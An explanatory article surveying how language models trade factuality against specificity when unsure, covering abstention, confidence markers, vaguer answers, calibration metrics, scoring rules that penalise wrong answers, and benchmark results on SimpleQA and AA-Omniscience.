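# Hedging or declining to answer: how language models trade factuality against specificity

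## What a language model can do when it is unsure of a fact

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it has learned from a very large body of writing. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Its answers mostly agree when a fact is well documented, but on other facts they contradict each other, so some of them must be false.

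A language model asked several times when Albert Einstein was born might give dates that disagree on the day and month but all fall in 1879. Ellinger and Groh (2026) use this example in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* to introduce an experiment in fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The true date is 14 March 1879, so a model that returns one of these answers may well give a false date, even though every answer has the right year. Here, "unsure" implies nothing about a feeling of doubt and means only that a model's sampled answers disagree in this way, or that it scores low on one of the other measurements described below.

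Not long ago, language models ordinarily gave one sampled answer as if it were settled. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) put short factual questions to five Gemini and GPT models of the time. Without special instructions, the models expressed no uncertainty in any answer and declined only about 1% of the questions, although their answers varied considerably under repeated sampling. An unsure model has three alternatives to guessing in this way.

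| Response | Example | Checked against 14 March 1879 | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer (abstention) | "I don't know." | Nothing to check | No date at all |
| Answering with a confidence marker | "Probably 10 March 1879." | The date is false | A full date and a warning |
| Answering less specifically | "In 1879." | True | The year only |

Declining avoids the error but also withholds the year. The marker warns the reader but, as Ellinger and Groh point out about this wording, leaves it unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. The answer "in 1879" shows which part is reliable but omits the day and month. A speaker can also combine a marker with a less specific answer ("in 1879, probably in March"). Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat all three responses as choices of how many possible states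 of the world to leave open, with abstention leaving them all open.

### Two kinds of hedge

"Probably 10 March" and "in 1879" are both hedges in the everyday sense, but linguists had noticed the difference between them by the early 1970s. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) applied the term to "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is a bird without qualification, while "a penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it. Adding "sort of" therefore changes the conditions under which the sentence is true. Lakoff also reported an observation by Robin Lakoff about "I suppose that Harry is coming", which he described as a hedged assertion. This hedge qualifies the act of asserting and leaves the content (Harry is coming) unchanged.

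Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk divided hedges into two kinds in 1982, in a study of how physicians talk to one another. Viadrina's *Hedging*, an online survey of the linguistic literature, gives their examples. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an *approximator*, a hedge that changes the content and therefore the truth conditions. "I think his feet were blue" contains a *shield*, which indicates how committed the speaker is to the content without changing the truth conditions. Confidence markers are shields. Less specific answers function like approximators, but usually have clearer boundaries. A checker must decide whether 1879 is close enough to "about 1880", whereas "in 1879" covers a definite period. Most of the less specific answers in the research on language models have such clear boundaries, such as a year, a country or a profession.

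John Skelton objected in 1988 that the classification seems "sustainable only in the abstract" and describes sentences on the page better than language in use, a view Viadrina quotes with approval. A speaker who says "sort of blue" may be protecting himself just as much as one who says "I think". This is a fair objection about conversation, but it matters less when someone checks a model's sentence against a reference, because the check looks only at the sentence on the page. "I think it was 10 March" fails that check and "in 1879" passes it. The objection matters again when the question is how a reader interprets either sentence.

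### Factuality and specificity

*Factuality* is the share of a model's answers or claims that are true when checked against a reference. If a model declines some questions, only the answers it gave count, so a model that answers only the easiest tenth of an exam can have excellent factuality. Comparing models therefore also requires the *answer rate*, the share of questions each model answers.

Checking answers requires a rule for those that are vaguer than the reference. Jiang and colleagues note that many automatic metrics reject an answer simply because its level of detail differs from the reference, which would mark "in 1879" as wrong when the reference is more precise. They changed the instructions to their automated grader so that it does not penalise generality. Ellinger and Groh likewise accept a correct year where the reference has a full date, but they count an answer more detailed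 than the reference as incorrect because the reference cannot confirm the extra detail.

*Specificity* is how many possibilities an answer rules out. For dates, we can count them. If a person could have been born on any day in a window of 1,000 years (the window that Ellinger and Groh use), there are about 365,000 candidates. A full date leaves one, a year leaves 365, and a century leaves about 36,500.

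Factuality and specificity trade off because making an answer less specific can make a false answer true, but never a true answer false. If Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, then he was born in 1879, but the year doesn't imply the day. A vague enough answer is safe but useless. For example, "at some time in the last thousand years" is true of Einstein and of nearly everyone else a user might ask about. Adding a confidence marker changes neither factuality nor specificity. "Probably 10 March 1879" rules out the same 364 other days of that year as "10 March 1879", and is equally false. Judging confidence markers therefore requires a different measure.

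### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of the claims that a well-calibrated model marks as 70% sure, 70% are true. With C for the stated confidence and Z for the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the condition for perfect calibration as

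Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C.

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To estimate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bins.

*Discrimination* is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

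A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones at all. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right, and attaches "75% sure" to every answer. Its calibration is perfect because 75% of those answers are correct, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers all have the same score. The score therefore doesn't help in deciding when to decline. With a cut-off at 70%, the model answers every question and makes 25 errors, and with a cut-off at 80%, it answers none.

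Suppose another model gets the same 75 answers right but gives 90% confidence on 80 of its answers, of which 72 are correct, and 15% on the other 20, of which 3 are correct. This model is also perfectly calibrated (72 of 80 is 90%, and 3 of 20 is 15%), but its AUROC is 0.82. If it declines to answer the 20 doubtful questions, it makes 8 errors instead of 25 and loses only 3 correct answers.

The opposite combination is also possible, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows with a similar toy case. A model that assigned 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would rank every right answer above every wrong one, but it would be far too confident in the wrong ones.

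Some real systems produce something close to the constant 75%. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), two scores obtained by prompting had low calibration error largely because they clustered near the overall accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated signal that separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The signal's AUROC is 0.71, which the paper finds consistent with published values. To bring its error rate down to 5% by declining, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers. Good calibration is therefore little guide to whether a model can decline wisely. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ranking property and notes that the literature has both senses. Below,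 the word always means agreement with frequencies.

### Where a confidence score comes from

All three responses require a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers mostly get it from agreement among repeated samples, token probabilities, or the model's stated confidence.

Yona and colleagues sample 20 further answers to the same question and define the confidence in a claim as the share of samples that do not contradict it. In the Einstein example, suppose that 8 of the 20 samples give 14 March 1879, 7 give 10 March 1879 and 5 give other days of that year. Twelve samples contradict "14 March 1879", so its confidence is 0.4, while none contradicts "in 1879", so its confidence is 1. The same samples thus provide a score for each level of detail, which a method needs to choose between them.

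The method has to compare answers by meaning, because "1879" and "he was born in 1879" are the same answer. Earlier methods grouped answers using a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Jiang and colleagues found these groups noisy, so they instead ask a language model to list the distinct answers in a single call before counting how many samples match each. Comparing samples requires no access to a model's internals, but it multiplies the computation for each question by the number of samples, and the grouping adds more. Tao and colleagues, who compared 80 models, left this method out partly because of the extra computation.

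Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them when it produces a single answer. However, a user who sees only the text of a commercial model may have no way to obtain them. The score in Tao and colleagues is based on the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long but can also hide uncertainty about part of an answer. For example, a date might have three tokens, with probability 0.4 for the day, 0.9 for the month and 1 for the year. The probability of the whole date is 0.36, but the geometric mean is about 0.71, partly because the certain year offsets the uncertain day.

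The easiest measure of confidence to get is a number the model reports along with its answer, since any model that produces text can supply one. For long answers this may be the only practical choice. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have the model rate every claim in a biography in one prompt. In a variant of this method, a second model converts the hedging words in the answer into a score. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Tao and colleagues found that this variant beat both the model's own numbers and the token probabilities, in calibration and in discrimination. Part of its success with small models arose because their answers often failed to follow the instructions. The second model rated such answers as uncertain, and many of them happened to be wrong.

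Self-reported confidence has a bias that agreement among samples does not share in the same form. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as a user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that asking for confidence after the model answers generally works better than asking before, though asking before takes less compute. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking afterwards raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics, but the gain on factual recall was modest. Among the 15 recent models that *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested on 200 questions, the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

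None of these numbers measures truth directly. A model that has learned a false association can repeat it in all 20 samples, assign it high token probabilities, and report high confidence in it, which is why Ellinger and Groh distinguish confidence from correctness. A score can be used to judge factuality only after someone has compared it with answers whose truth is known.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

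Papers on these methods use "coverage" for three different quantities. In work on *selective prediction*, where a model may decline to answer, coverage is the share of cases it answers. Goren and colleagues explain that usage, but for edited texts they use the word to mean the share of the original answer's information that survives editing. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a bounded error rate on new cases, coverage is the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the true one. If a method returns a range of years for each person, 90% coverage means the range includes the right year nine times in ten.

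These measures can differ widely for the same system. A system that always replies "between 1000 and 2000" to date questions about modern scientists answers every question and has nearly perfect coverage in the conformal sense, but it keeps almost none of the information in a full date. From here on, "coverage" has only the conformal meaning, *answer rate* means the share of questions answered, and *retained information* means the share of information that survives editing.

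## The case for declining to answer

A false answer can do more harm than no answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for filing legal research that contained cases a language model had invented. The lawyers believed the cases were real. If the model had replied "I don't know", they would have had to keep searching, but with no invented cases to file.

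Goren and colleagues recall a more expensive mistake, from Google's introduction of its chatbot Bard in February 2023. A demonstration of Bard included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures had been taken nearly two decades earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. Declining to answer would have avoided the error, but Goren and colleagues conclude that Bard needed only to leave out the claim that the pictures were the first.

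The harm from an invented answer depends on the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit.

"I don't know" is also easy to understand and to score. SimpleQA, a widely used test of 4,326 short factual questions, needs only three grades: correct, incorrect and no answer. Vaguer answers require finer judgements. The grader in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) marks "25" as partially correct when the reference answer is 24.8, but marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is software version 1.5.0. Abstention has borderline cases too, though fewer. The same grader counts a reply as declined if it says it doesn't know and then mentions two possible names, even when one is right.

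Some ignorance is unavoidable because many facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for an idealised version of such facts. After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, its rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

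The bound applies to models that are weakly calibrated to their training text, and later training can break that calibration by teaching a model to decline. In an extreme case described in the same paper, a system answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. Extra knowledge alone can't prevent every falsehood, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

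### Answering only above a threshold

In *selective prediction*, a model proposes an answer and a rule decides whether to release it. The usual rule releases only answers whose confidence score is above a threshold. This idea, also known as the reject option, is much older than language models. C. K. Chow analysed it for pattern recognition in 1970 and showed that, if the probabilities are accurate, no rule makes fewer errors than a confidence threshold while rejecting the same share of items. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed a theory of the trade-off between errors and rejections for machine-learning classifiers in 2010.

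Two quantities describe the result: the error rate among the questions answered, called *selective risk*, and the answer rate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with perfectly calibrated confidence. Its confidence is 95% on 40 answers (38 are right), 80% on 20 (16 right), 60% on 15 (9 right), 40% on 15 (6 right) and 20% on 10 (2 right). Raising the threshold changes its results as follows.

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error among answered |
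|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71 | 29 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 63 | 12 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate among answered questions against the answer rate (the older meaning of "coverage"). This model's error rate falls from 29% when it answers every question to 5% when it answers 40. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better.

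The shape of the curve depends on how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If every answer had the same confidence, the model could only decline questions at random. The curve would then be flat, because declining more questions would not make the remaining answers more accurate on average.

The curve shows which combinations of error rate and answer rate a model can reach, but not which to choose. One approach is to fix a tolerable error rate and look for a threshold that meets it. Conformal methods can do this with a statistical guarantee. Another approach is to assign a penalty to errors.

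### The break-even rule

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring tests so that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Each question would state this rule, with an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident".

The penalty has this form because it makes t the break-even point. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score from answering is

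p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Declining scores 0, so answering scores higher on average when this expression is positive. Multiplying the expression by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore the better choice exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and it should decline. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip: a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds. The 2026 article has the correct value.)

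With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while one with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.5.

Under this rule, the total test score of the hypothetical model above is the number of right answers minus the penalty times the number of wrong ones.

| Threshold used | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
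|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **71** | 42 | −16 | −190 |
| 0.5 | 63 | **51** | 27 | −45 |
| 0.75 | 54 | 48 | **36** | 0 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 36 | 32 | **20** |

In each column, the score is highest where the model's threshold equals t, because the model's confidence is calibrated. An overconfident model would answer questions it should have declined, and it would lose more as the penalty increased.

If a wrong answer loses L times as many points as a right answer earns, guessing breaks even at a confidence of L/(1 + L). In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues mostly use an equivalent version that gives partial credit for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

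### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. This sets t to 0 in the rule, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, which is better than the zero it would get for admitting ignorance.

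Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for false answers won't change much while the main tests still reward guessing.

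Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. According to OpenAI, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by right answers, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the *open rubric*, a question that includes its own scoring rule, so that the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. They tested whether this would make a simple safeguard more attractive to developers. The safeguard generates two answers to each question and asks the same model whether they agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

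The safeguard lowered the scores of all four models tested under ordinary grading, but with open rubrics it raised all four scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, though, the safeguard never declined and instead chose the better of the two answers.

This experiment shows which method would rank higher on a scoreboard. It doesn't show that developers would respond by training more careful models, or how much of the present error rate is due to test scores. The algebra is correct, but the claim about its effect on the industry still rests on a plausible argument about incentives.

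### How often deployed models decline

The same experiment shows how often recent models answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA without web search. The share of wrong answers is each model's score with no penalty minus its score with a penalty of 1, and the share declined is what remains after correct and wrong answers. These are the percentages when the questions included no information about scoring, with and without the two-answer safeguard.

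| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Three of the four models almost always answered. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions, yet 45% of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same as for GPT-5 (47%). A high abstention rate therefore does not guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable.

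Stating the penalty made the models decline more often in nearly every case, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, penalizes wrong answers in its main score. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The benchmark contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

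Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%, or 49% of all questions. The table converts the published figures in this way.

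| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% |

The row for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, is less certain than the others because it relies on second-hand figures from the website Live in the Future, which reports 57% right answers and a hallucination rate of 86%. The site divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every right one, but the two percentages have different denominators, and the correct ratio is about 0.65. If the figures are accurate, GPT-5.5 answers many more questions correctly than GPT-5 and gives fewer wrong answers overall, but it declines even less often when it lacks the right answer.

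At launch, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have come fourth. This reflects badly on the models, but it is also a weakness of the score, which ranks a useless system above most useful ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point. No model exploited the weakness, as even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

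### What silence costs, and where it is worth the cost

The main objection to abstention is that it discards partial knowledge. If only the day and month of Einstein's birth are in doubt, declining to answer also withholds the year. The loss grows with the length of the answer. As Goren and colleagues note, a biography may have dozens of sentences, and declining to write it because of a few doubtful dates leaves the reader with nothing.

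Declining to answer also withholds complete answers that would have been right. More of them are lost when the model's confidence is poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as in the simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

On SimpleQA, the number of right answers lost for each error avoided varied by model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two-answer safeguard removed 19 percentage points of wrong answers and 10 points of right ones, or about one right answer for every two errors avoided. For GPT-5, it removed 30 points of wrong answers and 7 points of right ones. The safeguard is therefore worth using with Gemini 3 Pro if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and with GPT-5 if it does more than about a quarter as much.

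A model's own decisions to decline can be much better than this. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini without mentioning the scoring, it declined 63% of the questions, got 16% right and got 21% wrong. When the instructions told it to guess, it declined almost nothing, and it got 22% right and 77% wrong. Declining had therefore lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions but avoided 56 wrong ones, which gives a better score under almost any penalty for wrong answers.

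These figures don't measure the partial knowledge lost when a model declines to answer, since SimpleQA gives no credit for a correct but vaguer answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation in the preprint, where they call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" and mention hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. Their complaint about ordinary grading applies to all of these. For example, a student who writes "sometime in autumn" gets no more credit than one who leaves the answer blank.

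In some settings, though, partial knowledge is of little use. A lawyer can't cite "a case from the 1990s about airline liability". Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three false answers, among them "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The Production Guild of Great Britain uses these initials, but answering only that they belong to some organisation would have been little help. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that withholding doubtful answers may be preferable where users disregard statements of low confidence.

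Declining to answer can also be useful when the question can go to a more reliable source. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know relatively little but often decline, may suit systems that can send questions to external tools. If the model gave a confident wrong answer instead, the system would stop without consulting those tools.

The break-even rule can account for this by giving silence a value v instead of 0. Answering is then better when p is greater than (L + v)/(1 + L), where L is again the penalty for an error. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75 if silence has no value. It rises to 0.85 if declining triggers a search worth 0.4 of a right answer. It falls to 0.5 if the user has nobody else to ask and silence is as bad as a right answer is good (v = −1).

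## The case for answering and stating the confidence

The break-even rule for declining depends on how much harm an error would do, which a model usually has no way to determine and which can differ between readers. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in a date. A quiz player who gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer should use the date, because the break-even point is 50%. An editor for whom an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good should leave it out, because the break-even point is 75%. A model that declines below a fixed threshold will serve one of them badly. If it gives the date and states its 60% confidence, each reader can apply their own threshold.

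*Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) aims for "always providing an answer while appropriately conveying the associated uncertainty". This idea was already known as *linguistic calibration*, which Sabrina Mielke, Arthur Szlam, Emily Dinan and Y-Lan Boureau introduced for chatbots in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2022). A model is linguistically calibrated if the confidence it puts into words matches the likelihood that its reply is correct, as Band, Li and colleagues summarise the definition in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). Replies such as "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles" should then be right about as often as the wording suggests.

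Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaFaith*, a later study of confidence markers, that the 2022 method required access to the model's internal representations and used a limited scale of confidence. The definition was limited too, since it covered only replies that make a single claim. A paragraph makes many claims, some true and some false, so it has no single probability of being correct.

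### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Band and colleagues solved this problem by testing the reader's beliefs instead of the text. Suppose someone reads a text z and later faces a question x on the same subject. The reader uses the text to form a forecast f(x, z), which assigns a probability to each possible answer. For example, if a doctor reads a note that gives condition A a 60% probability and mentions B and C as alternatives, the doctor's forecast might be 60% for A and 20% for each of the others.

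A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if its texts lead that reader to calibrated forecasts. For the answer that the reader thinks most likely, the condition is

Pr(the top answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β between 0 and 1.

Stronger versions of the definition require the same of every possible answer, or of the whole forecast at once. Every version depends on how the reader interprets the wording. If one person takes "I believe" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, the same texts can't be calibrated for both.

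Shengjia Zhao and colleagues gave the definition a practical justification in 2021, when they proved that people with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss from a way of making decisions. They can therefore do well by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under their forecast. The doctor can use a model that is sometimes wrong, as long as the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time.

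### Rewarding honest probabilities

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in two stages. In the first, *summary distillation*, Llama writes many paragraphs answering the same request. A stronger model combines them into one paragraph and adds confidence statements based on how often each claim occurs. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary reports those levels of confidence, in numbers or in words. Fine-tuning on the requests and their summaries then teaches Llama to write such a paragraph in one attempt.

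The next stage uses *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that makes outputs more probable if they earn a high reward. A language model turns a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph, and Llama writes the paragraph. A simulated reader then tries to answer the original question from the paragraph alone. The reader consists of two fine-tuned models, one to extract candidate answers and one to give each a probability. Llama's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

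One request was about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples. The trained model gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, the right answer, and 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. If a reader adopts these probabilities, the model's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, log 0.75 = −0.29. The reward would have been log 0.15 = −1.90 if *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* had been right.

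The logarithm is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. To see why, suppose that an answer is right with probability p and the forecast gives it probability q. The expected score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the score is highest at q = p. With p = 0.6, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of −0.67. A forecast of 50% has −0.69, a forecast of 90% has −0.98, and complete certainty has minus infinity, because it would sometimes assign the true outcome zero probability.

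A simpler reward, equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, would not work. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For p = 0.6 this is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1, so the model would learn to state full confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

The simulated reader scores each candidate answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1, and a paragraph could get a high reward by making several incompatible answers all seem likely. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to the difference between the total and 1. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its behaviour after the fine-tuning stage, which discourages it from exploiting other quirks of the reader.

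### What the training achieved

The strongest comparison using the same Llama model is a version that Band and colleagues also trained by reinforcement learning, but only to include the right answer. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error. For the trivia and science tests, accuracy is the share of questions where the reader's top answer is right. For the biographies, it is the share of claims that are true.

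| Test | Trained for right answers only | After summary distillation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated readers | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
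| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The training questions came only from TriviaQA, but the improvement carried over to the other tests, including biographies, a task the model was not trained on. It also carried over to human readers, although the training used only a simulated one. Both kinds of reader were told to ignore what they already knew about the question.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. In the column for right answers only, the calibration error equals the error rate (100% − 63.3% = 36.7%), because a paragraph without confidence markers leaves the reader certain of one answer. Almost any reasonable marker would reduce that error. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy, would reduce it to zero, so Band and colleagues also checked that the model used a wide range of confidence levels. On TriviaQA,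 accuracy rose with confidence across that range.

Asking GPT-4 to include probabilities reduced its calibration error on TriviaQA only from 0.220 to 0.212. But when the prompt included eight worked examples of summaries with confidence statements, the error fell to 0.119, close to the 0.108 that Llama, a weaker model, reached after two stages of training. GPT-4 was also right far more often than the trained Llama (80% against 65%).

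The markers are much less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. In biomedicine, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is still 34 percentage points. The biographies also contain errors that percentages don't capture. For example, the trained model wrote of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne is South African, so the sentence misleads the reader even though it admits doubt.

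The gain in accuracy on biographies has a different source from the gain in calibration. Band and colleagues set out to teach the models confidence markers, but the trained models also tended to make less precise claims, which are more often true. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to this tendency.

### Faithfulness to the model's own uncertainty

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with the world. Yona and colleagues compare it instead with the model's own tendency to give the same answer again. They define the *decisiveness* of a claim as the probability that someone would give it after reading only the response. "He was born in 1961" is highly decisive, and "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is less so. The model's *intrinsic confidence* in the claim is the agreement among its samples, as before. The *faithfulness* of a response is then

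1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims.

Suppose a response says that Einstein was a physicist (decisiveness 1, confidence 1) and that he was perhaps born on 14 March (decisiveness 0.6, confidence 0.4). The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1, so the faithfulness is 0.9. Needless hedging lowers the score in the same way as missing hedges.

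A plain average over questions would favour confident models, because decisive answers suit most of their claims. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. A model that always answers decisively scores about 0.5 on this measure, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 averages 0.5.

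With an ordinary prompt, all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions that included many obscure subjects. Adding examples of good hedging lowered that model's score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly related, since the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

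Yona and colleagues also tried instructing models to give a less specific answer when unsure of the details, and this scored between 0.51 and 0.54. The score is a poor measure of such answers because it weights all confidence levels equally. A model that replaces a doubtful date with a year it gives every time it is asked has become more reliable, but the equal weighting keeps that improvement out of the score.

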